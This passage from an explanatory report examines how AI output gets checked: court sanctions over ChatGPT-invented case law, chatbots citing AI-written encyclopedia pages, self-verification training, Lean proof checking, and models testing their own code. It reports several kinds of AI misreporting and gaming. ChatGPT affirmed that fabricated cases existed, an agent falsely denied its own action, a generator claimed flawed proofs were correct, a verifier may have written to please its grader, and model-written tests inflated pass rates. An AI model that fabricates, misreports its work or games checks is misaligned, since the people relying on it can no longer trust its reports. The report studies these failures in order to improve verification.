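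Even when the judges are strong, a jury may be barely more accurate than the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the most accurate of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, and letting models debate their verdicts lowered accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the median verdict instead of the majority, and none of its juries reliably beat the most accurate judge.

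Li and colleagues had more success by replacing strong judges that duplicated one another. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In every case they found a panel whose errors were more varied and whose majority vote was more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. Some of the gain may be luck, because they searched thousands of possible panels and scored them on the same items they used for the search. Anyone copying the method can avoid this problem by choosing the panel on one set of answered questions and testing it on another.

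## Failures recorded in courts, search and software work

When a model wrongly confirms a claim in everyday use, usually nobody records the error. Courts are an exception because a judge who finds a false citation can order the lawyer to explain where it came from. The resulting court orders describe individual failures in more detail than benchmarks do.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year limit on such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this time limit. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search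 engine.

Judge Kevin Castel described what followed in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue the point, then for case law supporting it, and then for more cases. Six of the decisions it supplied did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals court ruling from 2019. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases and filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases it cited.

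In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the decisions. In a declaration that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, Schwartz said he asked ChatGPT for the six decisions and it generated partial texts with captions, legal analysis and further citations. Those texts went to the court on 25 April. They looked like the originals behind the earlier summaries, but ChatGPT had generated both, so the texts were not independent evidence that the decisions existed.

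Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the cases were available in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. His first affidavit suggested that he asked before submitting the cases. His second said that he asked only after Castel's 4 May order questioning the cases, when he already suspected they were fake. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. The exchange shows that ChatGPT confirmed a case it had invented, but not that its answer misled Schwartz. His request for copies of the cases is better evidence of harm, because he submitted the results to the court.

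Several other checks on *Varghese* were possible, and people eventually carried most of them out.

| Check | Result | Would a real case have given a different result? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking ChatGPT whether the case is real | Yes | Probably not |
| Asking ChatGPT for the decision | A plausible excerpt | Probably not |
| Searching for the citation | Schwartz could not find it | Yes |
| Looking up the cited page in the Federal Reporter, the published series of appeals court decisions | A different case, *J.D. v. Azar* | Yes |
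| Looking up the docket number | A different case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* | Yes |
| Asking the clerk of the appeals court | No party of that name since at least 2010 | Yes |

Looking up the citation would have settled whether *Varghese* was real. It gave a volume and page of a published series, and anyone with access to that volume could see a different case there. Schwartz knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation, and he did search for *Varghese*. When he found nothing, he supposed that the case might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access. Yet he had found two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase, so he had seen that a lookup could find a real case.

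The invented texts also contained contradictions. *Varghese* began as a woman's claim over the wrongful death of one man and became a different man's claim that an airline had refused to let him board. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent. A careful reader could have caught these faults without checking another source, though a better forgery would not have had them.

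Castel fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm $5,000 jointly. He said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

### Noland v. Land of the Free

Two years later, Amir Mostafavi, a lawyer in California, handled an appeal for Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent who had lost an employment suit. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), he wrote the first drafts of the briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them.

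Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false. The reply brief contained many more. The court ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000 and published the opinion as a warning, since no California court had yet addressed the problem.

In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, James Mixon, a managing attorney at the court, identifies the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok and writes that the four tools "amplified each other's fabrications". The court's opinion doesn't include that finding. It names all four tools as sources on which Mostafavi relied, but doesn't record what he asked each one or what it replied. It establishes only that the false quotations were still there after the other three tools had processed the text. Those tools may have approved the false quotations, added some of their own, or corrected only the prose because nobody asked about the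 citations. Controlled tests of cross-model review can distinguish these possibilities because the researchers keep the prompts and know where the errors are.

Checking whether a case existed was enough to expose *Varghese*, but it would not have been enough for Noland's brief, because most of the cases in it were real. The brief attributed two sentences about repeated motions for summary judgment to *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real 2011 decision. Someone who looked up the citation would have found the case and might have stopped there. Searching the decision's text for the quotation would have exposed the error, because the decision never mentions summary judgment.

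The other side's lawyers did not report the false quotations either, and they seem to have learned of them only when the court raised the matter. Because their interests were opposed to Mostafavi's, they should have been good checkers, but that opposition could help only if they looked up the quotations.

Because 21 of the 23 quotations were false, checking one at random would have had a 91% chance of revealing a problem. Spot checks are less reliable when a smaller share of the citations is false. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case, a lawyer defended himself by arguing that "only" 14 of 60 cited cases were invented. Someone who looked up three of the 60 at random would have had a 44% chance of finding only real ones. When the court asked the lawyer to explain the false citations, he filed more. In February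 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, noting that court orders had not stopped the lawyer from filing "unchecked, AI-generated submissions" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client*, 2026).

### From one lawyer's filing to a judge's order

Invented cases become harder to recognise once someone with more authority repeats them. Reason's *AI in Court* summarises a California appeal over a trial court's order that cited nonexistent cases. The opposing lawyer had cited them first. The appellant's lawyer did not notice that they were false and repeated them in a draft order, which the judge followed. The appeals court upheld the order because a party that had itself submitted the false cases could no longer complain about them.

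Someone reading that file without knowing its history would find the same authorities in both sides' papers and in the judge's order. Agreement between opponents usually deserves some weight because neither wants to help the other, but here both sides' authorities came from one source, and the judge's order repeated them.

Other decision-makers have relied on invented authorities. A database of such cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, includes a Québec arbitration award that relied on four nonexistent cases and a nonexistent scholarly work. A court annulled the award in April 2026. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had used false citations. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm also listed three of the cases ChatGPT had invented in their brief's table of authorities,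 but they caught and corrected the mistake.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a British crown prosecutor had cited an invented precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to an excerpt quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). If so, the prosecutor may have been using a search engine as usual and received the AI answer along with the links.

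This makes it less safe to check one model's answer with a quick search. The consultancy Midwest Frontier AI tried double-checking through Google 22 times. Five times, it got an inaccurate answer from Google's AI Overview, a summary that can appear above the ordinary results without the user asking for it. When no summary appeared, the testers switched to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which brought the total number of inaccurate answers to 12. The test is far too small to estimate how often this happens, but a user who means to look something up may be asking a second model instead. Opening the court's own copy of the decision avoids the problem.

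### AI-written pages as confirming sources

A user who opens the linked page may still be reading a model's output. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by AI. In January 2026 the Guardian tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with more than a dozen prompts and counted nine citations of Grokipedia, according to Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics*. The citations appeared mainly on obscure or sensitive subjects, such as Iranian politics, the pay of Iran's Basij militia, and the historian Richard Evans. None appeared on widely covered subjects such as the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol or the HIV/AIDS epidemic.

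Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about Basij pay and receives a figure with a link to an encyclopedia article that gives the same figure. If ChatGPT took the figure from the article, then the article, which a model wrote, is the only source. To corroborate the figure, the user has to follow the article's references to a document or a person with access to the facts, and check the figure against that source. If the references don't lead to such a source, the figure remains unsupported, even if many chatbots repeat it.

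The Guardian's test recorded a model's answer that relied on a web page written by another model, which is enough to mislead a user who treats the link as an independent source. This is the last part of a loop in which a model makes a claim, another model puts it on a web page, and the first model later finds the page and treats it as confirmation. The test did not record the full loop, and how often it occurs is unknown.

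Ahrefs, which sells tools for analysing search results, examined ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts. More than 263,000 responses referred to Grokipedia, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, which quotes The Verge. That is about 1.9% of the responses, compared with 2.9 million, or about 21%, for the English-language Wikipedia. The references covered roughly 95,000 separate Grokipedia pages, so a few popular articles can't account for them.

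The 1.9% is an average over Ahrefs' prompts, and the share may be much higher for obscure questions like those in the Guardian's test. It also covers only Grokipedia, not AI-written news stories, product reviews or blog posts, so the share of responses that cite any AI-written page must be at least as high and is probably higher. A citation of Grokipedia does not mean that the answer was wrong, so neither the Guardian's count nor the Ahrefs figure is an error rate.

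*Elon Musk's Grokipedia used as source in ChatGPT answers* (Herter, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT's web search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints and shows users its citations. The company also mentioned programmes to filter out low-credibility sources. Visible citations do help, and they allowed the Guardian to find the problem. But The Verge called Grokipedia a Wikipedia clone, and if a Grokipedia article repeats Wikipedia's text, citing both does not provide a second independent source.

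The same reports about Grokipedia can be counted more than once. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026) is an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents. Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, states that the citations have led to the spread of misinformation and fabricated sources. The explanation further down the page is more cautious, stating that Grokipedia's content "may contain inaccuracies and biases". A reader who takes the entry as the OECD's confirmation of the news reports would be relying on a model's summary of those reports, and the page states that its contents do not represent the organisation's official views.

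### Accounts that software agents give of their own work

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had falsely denied something it had done. When an agent works on software, the user often has better evidence than the agent's own account, such as the changed files, the test output, or a log of the commands it ran. Those records help only if the agent could not alter them and someone compares them with what it reported.

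In a smaller example, the consultancy Midwest Frontier AI analysed the 22 results of its search test by hand, then had Claude Opus 4.5 chart them. It checked every number in the chart because a model can change figures even when asked only to display or reformat them. The hand analysis did not depend on Claude, so comparing the chart against it would have revealed any changed number.

### What the counts include

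Charlotin's database lists cases in which a court or tribunal finds or implies that someone relied on material invented by AI. It excludes allegations alone, except in a few rulings where the suspected user was a judge. At the end of 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

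The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. These figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 over the year, which suggests that Charlotin added more than 200 older cases after their quarter had ended. The counts for the most recent quarters may grow in the same way, so the decline could be smaller than it looks.

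British counts depend heavily on the definition of a case. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in October, counting both suspected and confirmed cases. A month later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau searched only published judgments from that year, but it also included undisclosed uses of AI unrelated to false citations, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement. The two totals therefore can't be added together or used to calculate a trend.

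None of these totals counts failed checks by AI. Charlotin's database records who used AI, what was false and how the court responded, but not whether or how anyone checked the material. Many of the people in it may have checked nothing. Among 50 entries dated between 22 April and 6 May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Only four entries named an AI tool, and in three of those it was a legal research product (one from LexisNexis in two entries, CoCounsel in the other), so using a tool designed for lawyers does not remove the need to open the decision.

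Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He has developed an automated citation checker and offers demonstrations of it, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play the problem down. But the database can't show how common the problem is, because it doesn't record how many filings used AI and had no false citations. It also omits false citations that nobody noticed. The opposing lawyers missed the false citations in *Noland*, and both sides missed those in the California order.

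The court records show that invented citations can survive repeated questions to one model and, in *Noland*, even checks by several others. The records can't give the false acceptance rate of such checks, because invented citations caught before filing never reach a court. Suppose a second model caught 980 of 1,000 invented citations and lawyers filed the other 20. The courts would see 20 false citations, the same number as if the model had checked only 20 and caught none. A law firm could measure the rate for its own checks by saving its drafts, recording what the second model flagged, and looking up every citation, including those the model had approved.

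## When checks involving the same model do work

Some answers are easy for a model to check without any outside source. If it fills in a Sudoku grid, it can check that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are unchanged. These checks are short even if finding the solution took a long search, and they use only information already in the conversation.

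### Claims that are easier to check than to find

Checking a factorisation can take much less work than finding one. Someone looking for a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order won't reach 83 until the 23rd attempt, but someone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. The ease of checking depends on the form of the claim as well as its subject. If a model states that 8,053 is prime, which is true, there is no product to multiply out, and a checker using trial division has to try all 24 primes up to 89.

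A model has no such shortcut for checking a recalled date, such as that of the Jay Treaty. The table lists claims roughly from most to least suited to self-checking.

| Claim | Work for a model checking it unaided | What can decide instead |
|---|---|---|
| A Sudoku solution or a pair of factors | Far less than finding it | A short program |
| The result of a sum | About as much as the first calculation, though a different route may expose a slip | A calculator |
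| A proof in ordinary language | Usually less than finding it, but the checker must be able to follow every step | A proof checker, after someone translates the proof into its language |
| Code | Often about as much as writing it, because the checker must work out what the code should do | Running the code on cases with known results |
| A citation | As much as recalling it | The cited document |
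| A recalled date | As much as recalling it | A document that records the date |

An easy check is useful only if the model does it properly, and the models in Tsui's experiments often didn't. Two groups have tried to train models to do better.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring output more likely. The model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The model then judged some of its own answers and earned a reward only when its verdict matched the label. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that always judged its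 answers right would have earned only half the rewards.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained another copy of each in the usual way, rewarding it for solving the problems. To test the models as checkers, they had them judge solutions written by a different model. They also measured the models' own average score on six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Verdicts right, before training | Verdicts right, trained to solve | Verdicts right, trained to judge | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to judge |
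|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. The two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the largest model's checking accuracy rose almost as much from learning to solve (4.4 points) as from learning to judge (5.0). Accuracy depends on how many of the solutions were right, so these figures don't give the false acceptance rate.

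More surprisingly, models rewarded only for their verdicts solved about as many problems as models rewarded for solving them. They also wrote less, with the largest averaging 1,152 tokens per answer, compared with 4,458 for its counterpart. Alternating the two kinds of training raised the share of problems solved by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points over ordinary training.

The trained model's verdicts also helped somewhat in voting. Before training, counting the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own answers alongside the majority vote lowered its score on one of four tests from 14.3% to 10.7%. After training, its verdicts improved the vote on three of the four tests by 1.2 to 3.4 points and made no difference on the fourth. The 3.4-point gain was one extra problem on a 30-problem competition.

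The model improved because the reference answers gave it information about its mistakes that it could not have got by rereading its own work. But Chen and colleagues left out problems the model got wrong on every attempt, because they considered these beyond its ability. Many stable errors would fall into that group, so the method probably helps more with random slips than with misconceptions. The study tested only small models on mathematics.

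### A model that grades its own proofs

Reference answers don't work for proofs, because a faulty argument can end in the right number and many theorems have no number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used mathematicians' judgments instead. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a set of 17,503 mathematics contest problems. Mathematicians gave a sample of the proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score.

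A verifier trained only on scores could score a bad proof correctly but report faults that don't exist. So experts also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's judgment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96. Part of that increase may have come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are more accurate.

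The researchers next trained a generator to write proofs and grade its own work. Before this training, when it wrote and graded a proof in a single reply, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the verifier's score for the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy and quality of the generator's self-assessment at 0.24. The table shows the highest reward the generator could earn in different situations.

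| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for the proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw therefore always earns more than hiding it, and repairing it earns more still.

As the proofs improved, people took longer to grade them, and in the last two rounds of training the model's own judgments replaced the experts' entirely. The system drew many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check any faults they reported. If enough analyses agreed on the lowest score and passed that check, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the system labelled the proof correct. This last step risks circular reporting, because a proof with a flaw that the verifier always misses becomes an example of a correct proof for the next verifier to learn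 from. Shao and colleagues report that, in quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

In the final system, one model wrote, checked and rewrote the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, wrote 64 analyses of each proof, and rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Human experts graded the results and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 analyses, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

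This is the best evidence that one set of weights can both produce and check difficult work. A proof states its reasoning, so a fresh analysis can find a gap that an earlier one missed. However, the model failed to fully solve only four problems across the Olympiad, the Putnam and a Chinese competition, too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass 64 analyses. Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-level problems, but the grader was their own verifier, which the generator had learned to satisfy. The experts' grades are therefore much better evidence.

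### Leaving the decision to something else

A model can also take part in a check without deciding the result. It can write a program for a computer to run, or it can name a court decision and quote a sentence for another program to find in the published text. If the model's program crashes or the quoted sentence is missing, the check fails however confident the model is. A reader still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports a lawyer's argument.

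Mathematics has the strictest check of this kind. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof traces every step back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs usually have so many steps that only a computer can check them. Lean is a language for writing them, and a small program called its kernel accepts or rejects each one. AI can now write these proofs too. Hales reports that formalising a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human work, whereas Anthropic's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

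### The check of the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he published a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than a referee could read.

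The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several proof checkers accept it. None of these tests used Claude's assessment of the proof.

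The first test still depended on people, because a kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what Riemann meant. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months before the proof appeared. Claude therefore had to prove a statement that other people had already fixed. To rule out the substitution of a different statement, the community put Mathlib's version in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs compared it with the theorem Alpöge's code proved.

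However, Claude helped to check the proof as well as find it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein records that he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run his own tests. Claude had also written con-leche, one of the proof checkers that approved the proof, under close human supervision, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

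This was still very different from asking Claude whether the proof was right. Con-leche comes with its own proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and Lean's official kernel has checked that proof. Rubinstein published his scripts and logs. Another checker, Chris Bailey's nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and produced the same exported file. If Claude Code had misreported a result, their results would have exposed it.

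The certificate doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on the Lean code for thirteen steps that it didn't prove in full.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker can approve a correct proof of something nobody meant to claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because Lean accepts a false statement as long as nobody claims to have proved it.

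Someone trying to write the proof would notice that slip. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, since the proof then goes through. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

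The statement can also be too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement in Lean relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is some evidence, because many mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that weakened the theorem.

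### Bugs in the proof checker

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, passed both Lean's official kernel and an out-of-date version of nanoda, another checker. The disproof exploited unrelated bugs in the two, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

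Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist, used the case to question the value of extra checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught every one found. This answers Paulson only in part, because the mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a false proof in circulation, but it shows that the two programs do not share all their faults.

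Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that should fail in different ways. De Moura explains that con-leche's own proof rules out mistakes in its checking rules, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. So the developers also translated it into Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. There is little sign so far of models exploiting such bugs unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try it without being asked.

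### Models that write both the code and the tests

Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on tests that run the code on an input and compare the output with an expected result. Weak tests let bad code through no matter who wrote it. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) put code by three models into open-source projects and ran the projects' own tests. The paper's manual inspection of 212 changes found that code could pass these tests and still be wrong.

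A model that writes tests for its own code must also supply the expected outputs, and it may get those wrong in the same way as the code. *Coding Triangle* (2025) measured the effects of test inputs and expected outputs separately. When models wrote both, their programs' pass rates were up to 40% higher than on the real tests. When models wrote the inputs but correct programs supplied the outputs, pass rates were at most 5% higher. Most of the inflation in pass rates therefore came from the expected outputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that developers can't detect this problem by measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because a test with a wrong expected output runs just as much of the code.

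Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many faults models catch in their own code. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve programming tasks, and kept the programs that were wrong but passed at least half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in the conversation with its faulty program or in a new one with only the task. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

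Tests from the original conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from the new conversation detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question and revise their tests, did not close the gap when they could see the code. When asked to question and revise its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still detected fewer faults. The selection favoured subtle faults, so both rates would probably be higher in ordinary use. Because the models tested their own programs, the experiment can't show how many of the 75% of faults missed in the new conversation a different model would have found.

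Seeing faulty code harms a model's tests even when a person wrote the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 faulty methods (short units of code) from real Java projects, each with its later correction. One method should have treated two pieces of text as equal if their contents matched, but it returned "false" when Java stored them in different formats. A model given this code wrote a test that expected "false".

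| Code the models saw | Tests that expected the faulty behaviour | Tests that exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected | 0.46% | 8.51% |

When shown the faulty code, the average model wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behavior than tests that caught it. Models that were better at testing the corrected code also tended to be misled more often, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two rates. These models may have reproduced the code's mistakes more faithfully because they were better at working out what it did.

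Zhao and colleagues found a partial remedy that uses only the same model. They asked it to describe what the code was meant to do, removed the code, and had it write tests from the description. The average number of methods with at least one test that exposed the bug rose from 45 to 73. When the code stayed in the conversation with the description, the average was only 52. Some descriptions carried the bug over from the code. Even with the code removed, the tests missed the bug in about three-quarters of the methods.

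## How to measure independence between checkers

Published results seldom cover a team's exact checkers, prompts and subject, so a team that uses models to check claims has to measure the checkers' shared errors itself. It can start by writing down where each checker's verdict comes from, which takes almost no effort. It then needs claims it already knows to be true or false.

### A record of where each verdict came from

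This record describes two hypothetical checkers of the date of the Jay Treaty. The last column marks what they have in common.

| Field | Checker A | Checker B | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company X | Company Y | None known |
| Known lineage | Open model M | M, which Y trained further | M's weights and training text |
| Prompt | "Is 1795 correct?" | "Is 1795 correct?" | The wording, which contains the answer |
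| Conversation | New | New, with the writer's reasoning pasted in | None, but B now depends on the writer |
| Retrieved pages | An encyclopedia article | A news story that cites the article | The article |
| Tools | Web search | Web search and a calculator | Possibly the same search engine |

The other rows suggest something closer to one checker than two independent ones, even though the company names differ. For retrieved pages, the useful entry is the earliest source the team can trace, which American intelligence agencies also ask their analysts to cite.

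Song offers a similar list for reviews of a model's work. It covers whether the reviewer saw the original request, saw the conversation that produced the work, remembers an earlier round of review, has a role subordinate to the writer's, or is the same model as the writer.

Song's audit of his own data is a good reason to keep the raw output as well. In several runs of Claude's reviews, all 30 files had the same timestamp. In the run he excluded, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. He recorded the model names he had requested but not the versions the service ran.

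The record should include random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws) and any worked examples in the prompt. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern linking one model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer independently, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared a seed or a set of examples. The 200 verdicts from such a run may carry less information than 200 independent ones, so varying both the seed and the examples is safer.

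A provenance record can reveal that two checkers share an origin, but a record that shows no shared origin doesn't establish that they are independent. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 shared nearly all their mistakes, though there is no publicly known link between them.

### A test on 200 false claims

Suppose the team collects 1,000 answers from the model whose work it wants to check, and people compare each one with a reliable source. They find that 800 are true and 200 are false. Checkers A and B then judge all 1,000, and neither sees the other's verdicts. On the 200 false claims, they give these results:

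| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| A rejects | 15 | 125 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

False agreement is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%. A's false acceptance rate is 30% and B's is 25%, so independent errors would overlap on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the claims, which is 15. Rearranging the formula for false agreement gives the correlation:

r = (0.175 − 0.075) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.100 / 0.198 ≈ 0.50

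Kish's formula then gives 2 / (1 + 0.50) = 1.33 effective votes.

The team may find it easier to think about what A adds to B. B accepts 50 false claims and A rejects 15 of them, so A catches only 30% of B's errors. If the two checkers' errors were independent, A would catch 70%. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of B's errors that A catches "coverage", and it averaged about 40% for the probes in their study.

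Suppose that, of the 800 true claims, A accepts 720, B accepts 760, and both accept 700. Both checkers then approve 735 claims in total, of which 35 (4.8%) are false. If they had both accepted only 15 false claims, the error rate would have been 2.1%. The 20 additional shared errors therefore more than double the error rate among claims that both checkers approve.

These counts apply only to this writer and these two checkers. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error rates separately for each pairing of a model and its judge, because a judge's mistakes depend on which model's answers it reads. For ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, they subtracted a person's rating from each model's and correlated the differences, using 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

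### What each measure misses

Researchers describe shared errors with several numbers that are easy to confuse. All of the values below come from the same 200 false claims.

| Measure | Value | What it describes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | Whether two wrong answers match | How often both are wrong |
| Double fault | 17.5% | How often both are wrong | Whether high error rates or correlation caused it |
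| Pearson correlation | 0.50 | Overlap beyond chance | The error rates themselves |
| Tetrachoric correlation | About 0.74 | Correlation between assumed underlying tendencies to err | The error rates, and any pattern that doesn't fit a bell curve |
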